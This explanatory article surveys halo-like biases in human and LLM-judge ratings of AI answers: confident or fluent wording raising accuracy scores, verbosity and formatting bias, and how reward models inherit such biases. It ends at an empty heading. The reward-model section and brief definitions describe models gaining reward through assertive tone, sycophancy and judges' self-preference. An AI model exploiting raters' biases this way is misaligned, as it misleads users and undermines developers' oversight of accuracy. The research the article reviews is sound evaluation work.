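# Halo-like biases in human and model ratings of AI outputs

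## What a halo effect is and how AI answers are rated

The halo effect is the tendency of one impression of a thing to influence ratings of its other qualities. Psychologists first described it in ratings of people. It matters for AI because developers use ratings of language models' answers to train and compare the models, and those ratings come from people and, increasingly, from other language models.

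Suppose someone asks two chatbots for the capital of Kazakhstan, which is Astana. One answers, "I think it is Almaty, though I could be wrong." The other answers, "The capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty, without any doubt." Both make the same false claim. "I think" is a hedge, a phrase that lowers the stated certainty of a claim, and "without any doubt" is a strengthener, a phrase that raises it. The second answer has more assertiveness, meaning how confidently a text states its claims, whether or not they are true. A rater who scores factual accuracy alone should give both answers the same low mark. A rater with a halo-like bias gives the assertive answer a higher one, because its tone makes a better impression and the impression spills over onto accuracy. (The same rater could quite reasonably prefer the hedged answer for its honesty about uncertainty. That is a different criterion.)

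### Halo error and real correlation

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, after studying how army officers rated their men. In figures reproduced in the early textbook *Procedures in employment psychology*, one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets for intelligence had a correlation of .58 with leadership, .51 with physique and .64 with character, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When eight judges rated the same men, general ability for officer work had an average correlation of .67 with flying ability, a highly specialised skill. Thorndike thought such correlations were too high to reflect the cadets' actual qualities. On this reading, the officers had formed a view of each man as good or bad, and that view influenced every rating they gave him.

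But brighter cadets may really have been better leaders. William Cooper's 1981 review, *Ubiquitous Halo*, drew the distinction that later literature uses between true halo and halo error. True halo is the real correlation between two qualities, and halo error is how far the correlation between a rater's scores exceeds it. If scores for intelligence and leadership correlate at .58 and the qualities themselves at .40, the halo error is .18. Halo error can also be negative, when a rater's scores correlate less than the qualities do.

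That subtraction requires knowing the real correlation, which nobody knew for the cadets. Industrial psychologists later solved this problem by scripting job performances at set levels of each skill, filming actors in them, and using the average rating from a panel of experts as the true score. Using such tapes, Cooper found that the pattern of correlations in ordinary raters' scores closely followed the pattern in the true scores (r = .89), and less closely followed people's ideas of which skills resemble each other (r = .55). This suggests that raters pick up real correlations, but *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* found that they were not very sensitive to changes in them. Its subjects watched sets of tapes in which the real correlations varied widely, yet the correlations in their ratings changed only a little. Only extreme differences in the performances produced reliable differences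 in the scores. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research, because nobody had properly separated true halo from illusory halo.

An experiment avoids this problem by changing one quality while holding another fixed. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students one of two seven-minute interviews with the same Belgian psychology instructor, who acted warm in one and cold in the other. Students liked him much better when he was warm (5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale). Most who saw the warm version also found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them, and his accent, irritating. To check whether he had looked or moved differently in the two interviews, the experimenters played the tapes without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings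 of his looks and mannerisms hardly differed. The silent tapes could not show whether his accent had changed, so the evidence for a halo effect on accent is weaker.

Most of the students the experimenters asked denied that how much they liked the man had affected their other ratings. Those who had seen the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Asking raters whether an answer's tone swayed them is therefore a poor way to find out whether it did.

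Johnson and Vidulich (1956), in *Experimental Manipulation of the Halo Effect*, had 18 raters judge five well-known people on five traits, taking one person each day and rating all the traits. Another 18 rated all five people on one trait each day. If the correlations between traits came only from the people rated, the schedule should make no difference. Johnson and Vidulich concluded that halo comes partly from the raters' judgment. The remedy of asking for one criterion at a time rests on the same idea.

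### A simple model of a rating

The following model is illustrative, but it helps to keep the pieces apart. Let a rater's score on criterion k (accuracy, say) be

score_k = quality_k + w × impression + noise

where quality_k is the answer's true quality on that criterion, impression is how good the answer seems overall, and w is the weight that the impression gets. With w at zero, each score depends on its own quality and on chance. In the Kazakhstan example, let both answers deserve a 2 out of 5 for accuracy (generously), let the assertive tone raise the impression by 1 and the hedged tone lower it by 1, and let w be 0.5. The assertive answer then gets 2.5 and the hedged one 1.5, a full point apart with no difference in accuracy.

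Using one w for all criteria is a simplification, but it has some support. Solomonson and Lance (1997) compared theories of how halo error depends on real correlation and found that a rater's general impression had about the same influence across criteria, even where the real correlations varied widely.

In this model, a correlation between ratings is also not enough to show how large the halo effect is. Thorndike found a correlation of .58 between ratings of intelligence and leadership. Several values of w could explain that figure, even if there is no noise, the qualities and the impression all vary equally, and the impression is unrelated to either quality. If the actual qualities are uncorrelated, w is about 1.2. If they correlate at .40, w is about 0.65. If they correlate at .58, w is zero and the judge made no error. Likewise, when fluent AI answers also get high accuracy scores, we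 can't tell how much of this is a halo effect unless someone has checked the accuracy independently.

A positive w is not a mistake when the impression carries information that the rater lacks. A speaker is calibrated if their stated certainty matches how often they are right, so about 90% of the claims they make with 90% certainty are true. Imagine a chatbot that answers 100 questions assertively and 100 with hedges. If 90 of the assertive answers and 60 of the hedged ones are right, a rater who cannot check them is right to trust the assertive ones more. If 75 of each are right, tone carries no information about accuracy, and any weight on it is an error. If the chatbot is wrong more often when it sounds sure, the weight misleads the rater. Even with a calibrated speaker, tone is only a substitute for checking. Once the rater has looked up the capital of Kazakhstan, the phrase "without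 any doubt" should not affect the accuracy score.

Research on human raters also suggests that halo can either help or mislead. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study of interview ratings, notes that halo can make specific ratings more valid when the overall impression accurately predicts what they measure, so removing it may do harm. It also cites a case where the impression was misleading, in which people rated students' photographs for attractiveness and expected academic performance. The two ratings were closely correlated, but attractiveness did not correlate with the students' actual performance.

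### Ease of reading and judged truth

The impression can come from legibility as well as tone. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in easily legible blue or red and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the easily legible statements true more often than chance would predict, and the others at chance, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true. The usual explanation is that people notice how easily they take in a sentence (its processing fluency) and treat that ease as a sign of truth.

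The effect is real but small, at d = 0.13 in this experiment, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. Repetition, the other well-known way to make a statement easier to process, had an effect of d = 0.49 in a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues. The link between ease and truth can also be changed. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) trained participants to associate ease with falsehood, and participants learned this more readily when the ease came from colour contrast than when it came from repetition. People seem to learn from experience to use ease as a cue to truth, much as they might use confidence, and it is a fair cue when most of what they read is true. A later review by Schwarz (2020) still lists truth among the judgments that fluency affects, along with risk, trust and beauty.

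It is unclear how far this finding applies to chatbot answers. Legible print is very different from polished prose, and a rater who reads three paragraphs on tax law has more information to base a judgment on than a student who reads four words about a Chilean city. The finding makes it plausible that fluency affects accuracy ratings, but measuring the size of that effect requires studies of chatbot answers.

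### How people and models rate AI answers

The simplest way to rate AI answers is to ask people. A rater reads a question and an answer and scores the answer, either overall or on separate criteria such as accuracy, helpfulness and clarity. Or the rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. An overall score or a choice between two answers is a preference score. Preference scores are quick to collect, and for most questions developers have no answer key to use instead. But these scores don't include the rater's reasons.

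Human ratings are too slow and costly for the number of answers that training requires, so developers train a reward model on preference scores to predict how highly an answer would be rated. The reward model assigns each answer a number r, and a common assumption is that a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so that a lead of 1 corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the numbers until they fit the choices that raters actually made. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

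A rater's bias can pass into the reward model and then into the model trained with it. If raters choose assertive answers 62% of the time when the content is equally good, a reward model that fits their choices adds about 0.5 to the score of an assertive answer. The choices alone don't distinguish this bonus from the reward for being right, and a model in training can get it by changing its tone.

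An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare the answers of other models. LLM judges came into wide use after Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with one another. Rao and Callison-Burch write in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) that LLM judges now give verdicts on the individual criteria of a rubric (a written list of what a good answer must do), for benchmarks and as rewards in training. A judge can assess the whole rubric in one request or each criterion in a separate request. Rao and Callison-Burch use separate requests as their main method, and cite halo effects in human rating as one reason.

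Halo can be measured from the scores of a person or a language model, whether or not the model forms impressions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applies the tools of educational testing to language models that grade essays. It defines halo as the correlation that remains among a judge's sub-scores after a statistical model removes the effect of the writer's ability.

### Three patterns in the ratings

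Studies of AI ratings use words such as "halo" and "style bias" for findings that differ in kind.

In one pattern, raters give an answer a higher accuracy score when its wording is more confident or its layout tidier, even though its claims are the same. To show this, an experimenter needs two versions of an answer that differ only in style, and a separate score for accuracy. Hosking and colleagues used a similar design with human raters in 2023, varying how assertive the answers were.

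In another, a rater's score on one criterion affects their score on a second. For example, a rater may rightly mark an answer down for completeness because it omits half of what the user asked for, but also mark it down for accuracy even though it contains no mistakes. This can happen even when style plays no part. Evidence for it comes from changing one quality while keeping the other fixed, or from comparing scores that raters give together with scores they give separately. A high correlation between the two sets of scores is not enough, for the reasons Cooper gave.

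Style can also outweigh accuracy in the overall score. A rater may score a false answer and a true one correctly for accuracy, yet prefer the false one because it reads better. This is not a halo error, since every criterion has the score it deserves. Any fault is in how much each criterion counts towards the total. Only the first two patterns, in which one quality distorts the judgment of another, are halo effects in the strict sense.

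The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A rater who mistakes confidence for accuracy needs a way to check the facts. More fact-checking won't help if the rater has already checked them and still prefers the nicer prose, so the developer has to change the instructions or the weights. A preference score alone is consistent with all three patterns. A rater who picks the assertive answer about Kazakhstan may believe it is more accurate, or may know that both answers are wrong and choose by tone.

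Some related biases have separate names. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers when their content does not justify that preference. It is a halo effect only when length raises the score for some other quality. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears, such as first of two, regardless of its content. Self-preference, which some papers call self-enhancement bias, is an LLM judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Sycophancy is the answering model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth.

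## Experiments and field studies with human raters

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran two studies with crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) to find out what a preference score leaves out and whether a confident tone leads raters to miss factual errors.

### What an overall score captures

Hosking and colleagues' first study used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, drawn from four language models and the datasets' reference texts. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained each of ten types of error, including factual errors, refusals, irrelevance and repetition. A separate group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then fitted a Lasso regression, which predicts the overall score from the errors and drops predictors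 that add little. Each weight estimates how far the score falls when that error is present. Six of the ten error types had nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request had much smaller ones. The other four types were too rare (under 1% of outputs) to show whether they would affect raters' scores.

The low weight on factual errors has two possible explanations. Raters may have noticed the errors but cared more about style, or they may have missed them, since nobody had asked the second group to look. Another result gives the second explanation some support. The crowdworkers who marked errors also gave overall scores, and for almost every error type, their scores correlated more strongly with the errors than the second group's did. People who have just looked for mistakes seem to count them more, although they may also have wanted their scores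 to match the errors they had marked.

To check that raters were paying attention, the researchers mixed in answers that the same model had written to a different request. Crowdworkers scored the mismatched answer below the one next to it more than 97% of the time. But they also marked mismatched answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, even though being off topic doesn't make an answer either of those things. Under the instructions, correct but irrelevant information should pass on factuality, so a fault on one criterion seems to have lowered the ratings on others. However, some raters may have read "factually incorrect" as "wrong for this request". A rater could reasonably call a description of a toaster wrong if the request was for a description of a kettle.

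### Assertiveness and missed errors

In the second study, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions to the requests, telling the models to answer cautiously, assertively, or in simple or complex language. Five models produced 1,500 outputs, including a baseline without these instructions. Another group of raters confirmed that the tone had changed as intended, though they also found the simpler answers less assertive. Because the instructions could change how many errors the answers actually contained, the researchers acted as experts and checked 300 outputs for each error type.

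The table gives the share of answers that each group marked as factually wrong. It leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% at baseline to 24% under the cautious instruction.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

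Crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones. The authors, however, found the fewest errors in the cautious answers and more in the assertive ones. Complexity had no significant effect on the crowdworkers' factuality judgments.

It is less certain that the crowdworkers ordered the assertive and cautious answers wrongly than it first appears, because the authors checked few answers of each kind. Their 300 outputs covered five instructions, which leaves about 60 for each, and fewer without the refusals. Their percentages are consistent with 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones, a difference of 12 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to 27. The assertive answers may therefore have been no less accurate than the cautious ones. The crowdworkers judged far more answers, and their difference of 5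 points in the other direction is more certain, with an interval of roughly 1 to 9.

The crowdworkers' shortfall relative to the authors is more important for a halo effect. It was 22 points on assertive answers and 5 on cautious ones, a difference of 17 points with an interval of roughly 2 to 32. This is decent evidence that the shortfall was larger for assertive answers, but how much larger is very uncertain.

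It is unclear whether tone caused crowdworkers to see more errors in cautious answers, because the instructions to the model changed the content too. Asked for a sloe gin recipe, the cautious version of the model Command 52B wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin. The researchers labelled 14.6% of cautious answers as irrelevant, against 5.3% of assertive ones. Crowdworkers in the first study had marked off-topic answers down for accuracy, so irrelevance may explain some of the extra errors they saw in cautious answers.

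Length could also produce the pattern, because the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied human labels for whether a summary is faithful to its source. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. The researchers had five language models check each sentence, then compared the human labels with this strict rule and with the average of each model's verdicts across a summary. The average matched the human labels better than the strict rule did for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on two others. In a sample of summaries that people had passed, a reviewer rechecked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged and confirmed 61 as errors. A rater who averages like this might pass a long assertive answer with one false sentence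 out of ten and fail a short cautious answer with one out of two, regardless of tone.

Low effort probably contributed as well. Even at baseline, crowdworkers reported factual errors only about a fifth as often as the authors did. They were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned 60 pence per pair of answers at a median of over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes to check two answers for seven types of error. Raters this rushed may well judge by tone instead of checking. The study doesn't show that tone would sway someone who had looked up the facts.

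### Assertiveness, quality scores and RLHF

In Hosking and colleagues' data, overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. These correlations don't show the direction of influence, since good answers may come across as more assertive. The hidden instructions provide some experimental evidence, as assertive answers scored slightly above baseline and cautious ones scored lowest, though the cautious answers were also more often off topic.

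"Human Feedback is not Gold Standard" looked for signs that RLHF makes models more assertive. It compared Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, with Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without the same reinforcement learning step. At the same quality score, Llama 2's answers were more assertive. The paper treats this as preliminary evidence that RLHF raised assertiveness more than quality. Zhou and colleagues argued in 2024 that RLHF penalises hedges, which would also make answers more assertive. But the two models also differ in other ways, including size and developer, and the paper acknowledges that their training is not directly comparable. A better test would start from equivalent base models and change only the training method.

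### Changing the tone but not the content

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied how confident an explanation sounded by swapping individual words and keeping the rest of the text the same. They showed each of 800 people one explanation in which a model reasoned about whether the behaviour in an image and a short text was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound, and others had a planted omission, contradiction or invented detail. Each explanation was randomly given hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "without doubt") wording. Readers reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones.

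This is better evidence than the 2023 study provided that tone itself affects whether people report errors. It is weaker evidence that people become worse at finding errors, because the percentages appear to include the sound explanations, in which 15.5% of readers also reported an error. A confident tone may therefore make people less willing to report errors in general without making them worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning.

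The result also differs from a classic halo effect, because tone hardly changed readers' agreement with the verdict or their trust in the model (2.56 out of 7 for hedged wording, 2.70 for the other two versions). The confident wording seems to have made people read less critically without making them think better of the model.

This account fits an experiment by Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), *Label Over Logic?*, in which 505 people rated the logic of 32 news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. Only the stated author differed between groups. Fallacious comments averaged about 3.4 out of 5 when the label named a human author, with or without AI assistance. They averaged between 2.4 and 2.6 when the label named an AI, with or without human assistance, or when there was no label. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label. As with Nisbett and Wilson's instructor, information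 about the person affected ratings of something else, in this case the logic of the comments. People in the two human-author groups also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they scrutinised the comments less.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 304 people stated how strongly they believed a claim before and after reading an AI response. The responses varied in detail and confidence. Detailed responses with medium confidence changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses also changed beliefs, but were less effective at getting people to switch sides. The experiment measured persuasion, though, and a rater can give an answer a high accuracy score without having held an earlier view.

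### Length, hedges and telling right from wrong

Raters can trust an answer more without getting better at spotting wrong ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both trust and the ability to spot wrong answers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants read a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each was correct. In the main experiment, 179 people saw explanations with three lengths and three levels of stated confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". The answer to each question stayed the same throughout.

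Greater stated confidence and greater length both raised the participants' estimates. For one of the models, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The versions with no explanation had about nine words. The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one (guessing gives 0.5). The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This verbosity bias is a form of halo effect, since the extra words made people more confident in the answers with no sign that they helped people judge which were right.

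The effect of stated confidence is harder to interpret. Many of the low-confidence explanations also gave reasons for doubt, so their content changed along with their tone. For someone who cannot check an answer, trusting it less because it is hedged is a mistake only if the hedge is uninformative. When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The researchers reanalyzed existing ratings for this result and did not test the matched wording on new users.

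*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how well-placed and misplaced hedges affect whether people accept an AI's moves. The 210 participants judged recorded moves from a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI places it out of the person's sight. With the AI's original messages, participants accepted 78% of wrong placements and did no better than chance at telling correct placements from wrong ones (AUC 0.50). When the researchers added a precise description of the piece to every message and a hedge to the messages about wrong placements, participants accepted 36% of wrong placements and 74% of correct ones. The descriptions account for part of this improvement.

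The researchers knew which placements were wrong when they chose where to put those hedges. In another condition, they added hedges based on the model's uncertainty, which identified errors barely better than chance. Participants still deferred to the hedges, but their decisions did not improve. A developer who wants raters or users to rely less on tone could therefore make the tone more informative, but adding hedges indiscriminately would only lower trust in both right and wrong answers.

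### Rating several criteria at once

Evidence that ratings on one criterion affect ratings on another comes mostly from studies of material other than chatbot answers. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) collected 1,053 ratings of 200 conversations about which film to watch. Each rating covered 18 criteria, such as accuracy, trust and rapport. Most of the criteria fell into three highly correlated groups. One group included accuracy, usefulness, ease of use and transparency, and another included trust, satisfaction and intention to use. The researchers call this a pronounced halo effect.

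The observed correlation may be a halo effect, but the study had no independent measure of any quality, and accurate film recommendations probably are more useful. The study also averaged the scores of about five raters per conversation before computing the correlations. Averaging cancels much of the halo error peculiar to one rater, so the correlation that remains is either real or due to an impression the raters shared. Five criteria, including humanness and rapport, did not fall into the groups, but they were among the criteria raters agreed on least, and noisy scores correlate weakly with or without a halo effect. The conversations were also between two people, with no AI involved. For essays, Sunkavalli uses the halo in trained human raters' scores as a baseline for language models.

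In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, Ito and Kashima (2024) had crowdworkers rate 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles, all written by people, on coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. Workers rated a single criterion per task in one condition and all five together in the other. Rating the criteria together left the average score almost unchanged but made each worker's scores for a text more alike. The variance across criteria fell from 0.538 to 0.338 for reviews (37%) and from 0.558 to 0.404 for profiles (28%).

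A halo effect would produce this result, but the two conditions also differed in other ways. The researchers did not assign workers to conditions at random, and many workers took part in both. They published the single-criterion tasks on different days, so day-to-day changes in a worker's strictness would by themselves make those scores more varied. Workers also earned 2 cents for a single rating but only 5 cents for a set of five, which may have encouraged haste. In the joint condition, workers avoided the ends of the scale more, so the variance between different texts also fell, by 21% and 11%. The variance across criteria fell further, so avoiding the ends of the scale probably explains only part of that drop.

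Ito and Kashima also tried to correct joint ratings statistically, by adding a term for each worker's impression of each text. They used the average of 100 separate ratings as the true score. When five workers rated the reviews, the full model raised the correlation between estimated and true general quality from 0.338 to 0.423. It also improved the correlation for every larger group they tried, up to ten workers. The gains were less consistent for profiles and for individual criteria. A developer with only joint ratings might get better overall scores this way, but could not count on better accuracy scores.

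### Checking in everyday use

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) provides evidence from outside experiments on whether people check polished work less. It analysed 9,830 multi-turn conversations with the company's model Claude from one week in January 2026. About 12% involved an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Compared with users in other conversations, users in these conversations specified what they wanted more often, but were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points), point out missing context (5.2 points) or question the model's reasoning (3.1 points).

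Anthropic suggests that users may treat work that looks finished as finished, which would fit the experiments on scrutiny. But the comparison is between kinds of task and does not measure how polished each answer was. People who ask for a web page may care less about factual precision than people who ask about tax law. They may also run the code or show the draft to a colleague, and the conversation would not include those checks. To isolate the effect of polish, a developer would have to randomly assign users the same content in a plain or a finished-looking format, and record their checks both inside and outside the chat.

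## Tests of language models as judges

### Longer answers and agreement with people

Researchers can show an LLM judge the same answer many times with one feature changed. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used this method in a "repetitive list" test for verbosity bias. They took 23 model answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and placed the reworded list before the original. A five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the longer version. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3% of the answers (21 of 23), and GPT-4 failed on 8.7% (2 of 23). The judges declared a tie when the two answers were identical.

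These judges are now obsolete, but the test is a good one because it makes the answer longer without making it more informative. The judges gave only an overall verdict, so the test can't show which quality the extra text seemed to improve.

The same paper found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, excluding ties, while the human raters agreed with one another on 81%. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions, and the raters were 58 people, mostly graduate students. High agreement can't reveal a bias that people and the judge share. If both always chose the longer of two answers, they would agree every time, even when the shorter answer was right.

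Surface features predict human votes on MT-Bench. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, trained simple predictors on features such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedges. The predictors had no information about whether an answer was correct, yet they matched 67.4% of the human votes, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge could therefore agree with people well above chance without assessing the content. Voters may have chosen by appearance, or better answers may also be longer and tidier, and Chen and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

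Zheng and colleagues also found that a wrong answer could mislead GPT-4 on maths problems it could solve by itself. GPT-4 judged answers to ten questions, each in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 verdicts. That fell to 3 of 20 when it first solved each problem separately and then saw its own solution as a reference. A reference answer is an obvious remedy for a judge that mistakes style for accuracy, but it does not always work.

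### Hedges and strengtheners

In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called EMBER to test whether hedges and strengtheners change a judge's verdict. They used GPT-4o to add the phrases, and people checked the results.

EMBER has two tasks. In question answering (2,000 answers), the judge sees a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, which it marks correct or incorrect. In instruction following (823 pairs), it sees one correct and one incorrect answer and must pick the correct one. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed when the researchers added a phrase to a correct answer. The question-answering figures are for 844 correct answers by GPT-4.

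| Judge | Question answering, strengthener | Question answering, hedge | Instruction following, strengthener | Instruction following, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.1% | 47.4% | 11.6% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.2% | 4.2% | 6.2% | 16.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.3% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 19.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 3.8% | 3.2% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 19.8% | 3.0% | 5.6% |

In question answering, nearly all of GPT-4o's changed verdicts on hedged answers went from "correct" to "incorrect". Hedges also made GPT-4o more accurate on incorrect answers (88.6%, against 82.1% without them), so they pushed its verdicts towards "incorrect" whether or not the answer was right. This is close to a halo effect in the strict sense, because tone affected the verdicts even though the judge had the reference answer and had to assess accuracy alone.

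Some of these changes might be reasonable, since a judge could treat one of the hedges, "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", as declining to answer. People did not seem to read the hedges that way. Three groups of three people marked 100 answers using the same reference answers, and their accuracy was 87.3% for both neutral and strengthened wording and 87.0% for hedged wording. A sample this small could miss a difference of a few points, but probably not one as large as GPT-4o's. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study did report more errors in cautious answers, but they had no answer key.

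The instruction-following results are evidence against a simple preference for confidence. GPT-4o picked the correct answer 93.3% of the time when both answers had neutral wording. Adding a strengthener to the correct answer lowered this to 90.9%, and adding one to the incorrect answer raised it to 95.1%. All five judges shifted in the same directions. They generally preferred neutral wording to strengthened wording, and both to hedged wording.

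One possible reason is that the strengtheners made the prose odd. One answer in the benchmark reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds." A plain statement is already assertive, so EMBER measures the effect of adding a phrase about certainty more than the effect of an assertive tone in general.

### Formatting and length in newer judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five more recent judges on pairs of answers that should tie. In some pairs, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. The style bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means markdown always won. In other pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other, but the extra text was mostly filler. The verbosity score works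 the same way, and a negative score means the judge preferred the shorter answer.

The last two columns show how often each judge agreed with human votes on 400 MT-Bench comparisons, first with a basic prompt and then with a combined method. In the combined method, the judge scores the answers on five criteria, reasons step by step, and compares the answers in both orders. If the two verdicts differ, the result is a tie.

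| Judge | Style bias | Verbosity bias | Agreement, basic prompt | Agreement, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 65.0% | 65.7% |

The gains for Claude and Gemini Flash remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. But the combined method did not remove the bias. Claude's agreement with people rose by 11.5 points, while its style bias rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step reasoning alone was more effective against style bias, lowering it from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro. No method reduced verbosity bias in every judge.

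The best method also depended on the material. On LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially appealing one, step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%, while the combined method lowered Llama's from 66.5% to 53.5%. Soumik attributes the harm from swapping the order to the tie rule, which discards correct verdicts when one answer is better.

Whether a preference for markdown is a bias depends on whether markdown helps the reader. Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. This suggests that most of these judges overvalue formatting, although two people are too few to show what readers in general want. The preprint *Auditing the Judge* similarly criticises earlier bias research, arguing that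 researchers should check supposed biases against human preferences. Even if the model judges do overvalue formatting, that need not be a halo effect, because they gave only overall verdicts.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including assertiveness and length, and reports that most judges were severely affected by many of them. But Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report almost no verbosity bias in 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers and the judge's verdict was below 0.011.

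### Why the measured sizes differ

Newer models do not explain the disagreement, because all five judges that Soumik tested are also among the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, had a verbosity bias of 0.44 in one study and 0.001 in the other.

The two numbers measure different things. Soumik compared answers that differed mainly in added filler, so almost any preference counts as bias. Norman and colleagues used existing answers, which differ in many ways besides length. Some long answers contain more useful information, while others contain more padding. If a judge favors the useful information and penalizes the padding, the two effects could cancel out in a correlation. Norman and colleagues warn against concluding that verbosity bias is solved, because they used only one prompt and one measure.

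The same style bonus also has more influence when two answers are equally good. Suppose that tidy formatting adds 1 point to an answer's score, and that a judge chooses between answers by the formula given earlier for reward models. If the answers are otherwise equal, the tidy one wins 73% of the time, which is a bias score of 0.46. If the plain answer is better by 3 points, formatting raises the tidy one's chance of winning only from 5% to 12%.

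In EMBER, for example, a hedge on the correct answer lowered Llama-3-70B's accuracy by 16.5 points when the other answer was incorrect. Lee and colleagues also had this judge compare answers by GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, where both, one or neither might be correct. GPT-4o won 58.6% of these comparisons with neutral wording but only 22.8% when its answers contained hedges, a fall of 35.8 points. Style could therefore greatly affect comparisons between similar models, even if it rarely makes a bad answer win.

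The correlations in *Reliability without Validity* are also questionable. With 2,391 comparisons, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.02, so chance should have pushed some of the 21 values beyond 0.011 even if length and verdict were unrelated. The result also seems inconsistent with the finding that surface form predicts human votes on MT-Bench, because these judges agreed with about 80% to 85% of those votes, excluding ties. One possible cause is that the researchers ran each pair in both orders. If their calculation did not swap the lengths along with the answers, a real preference for longer answers would mostly cancel out. The audit is therefore weak evidence that verbosity bias has disappeared.

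### Edits that should change the verdict

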